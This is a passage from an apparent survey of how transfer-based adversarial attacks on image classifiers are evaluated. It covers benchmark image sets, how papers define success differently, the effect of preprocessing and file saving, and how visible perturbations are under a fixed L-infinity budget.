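Much of the field, including the 2026 benchmark, uses the same 1,000 images. If researchers keep choosing methods and settings that work on these images, some of the apparent progress may not carry over to other images. TA-Bench uses 5,000 images, which reduces the standard error of a 50% success rate from 1.6 to 0.7 percentage points. However, keeping only images that every victim classifies correctly favours images that are easy to classify, and these may be harder to attack.

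Papers also define success differently. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* defines it as the fraction of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. The 2026 benchmark divides by all the images instead. An attack that often fails on its surrogate, like the targeted logit attack, can look much better under the survey's definition.

Transfer also depends on what happens to the image before it reaches the victim. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop their input. When Li and colleagues included this step, the average success rate of I-FGSM fell from 13.8% to 12.2%. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as ordinary files before testing them, because some papers test values that no image file can store. Saving in a lossless format rounds away changes smaller than half a colour level, about 3% of the usual budget,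 so it should make little difference to rescaled steps.

Perturbations with a budget of 16/255 are often visible, and the $L_\infty$ limit doesn't measure how visible they are, because it doesn't account for how many pixels change or whether the changes form a pattern. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) added SSIM, which measures how similar two images look in structure. Zhao and colleagues later used five measures and a user study, and found that almost all transfer attacks were more visible than plain PGD under the same $L_\infty$ limit. Some of the gain in transfer may therefore come from making larger or coarser changes. An attack is also less useful to an attacker if people can easily spot its perturbation, even if it has the same budget and success rate as a less visible one.
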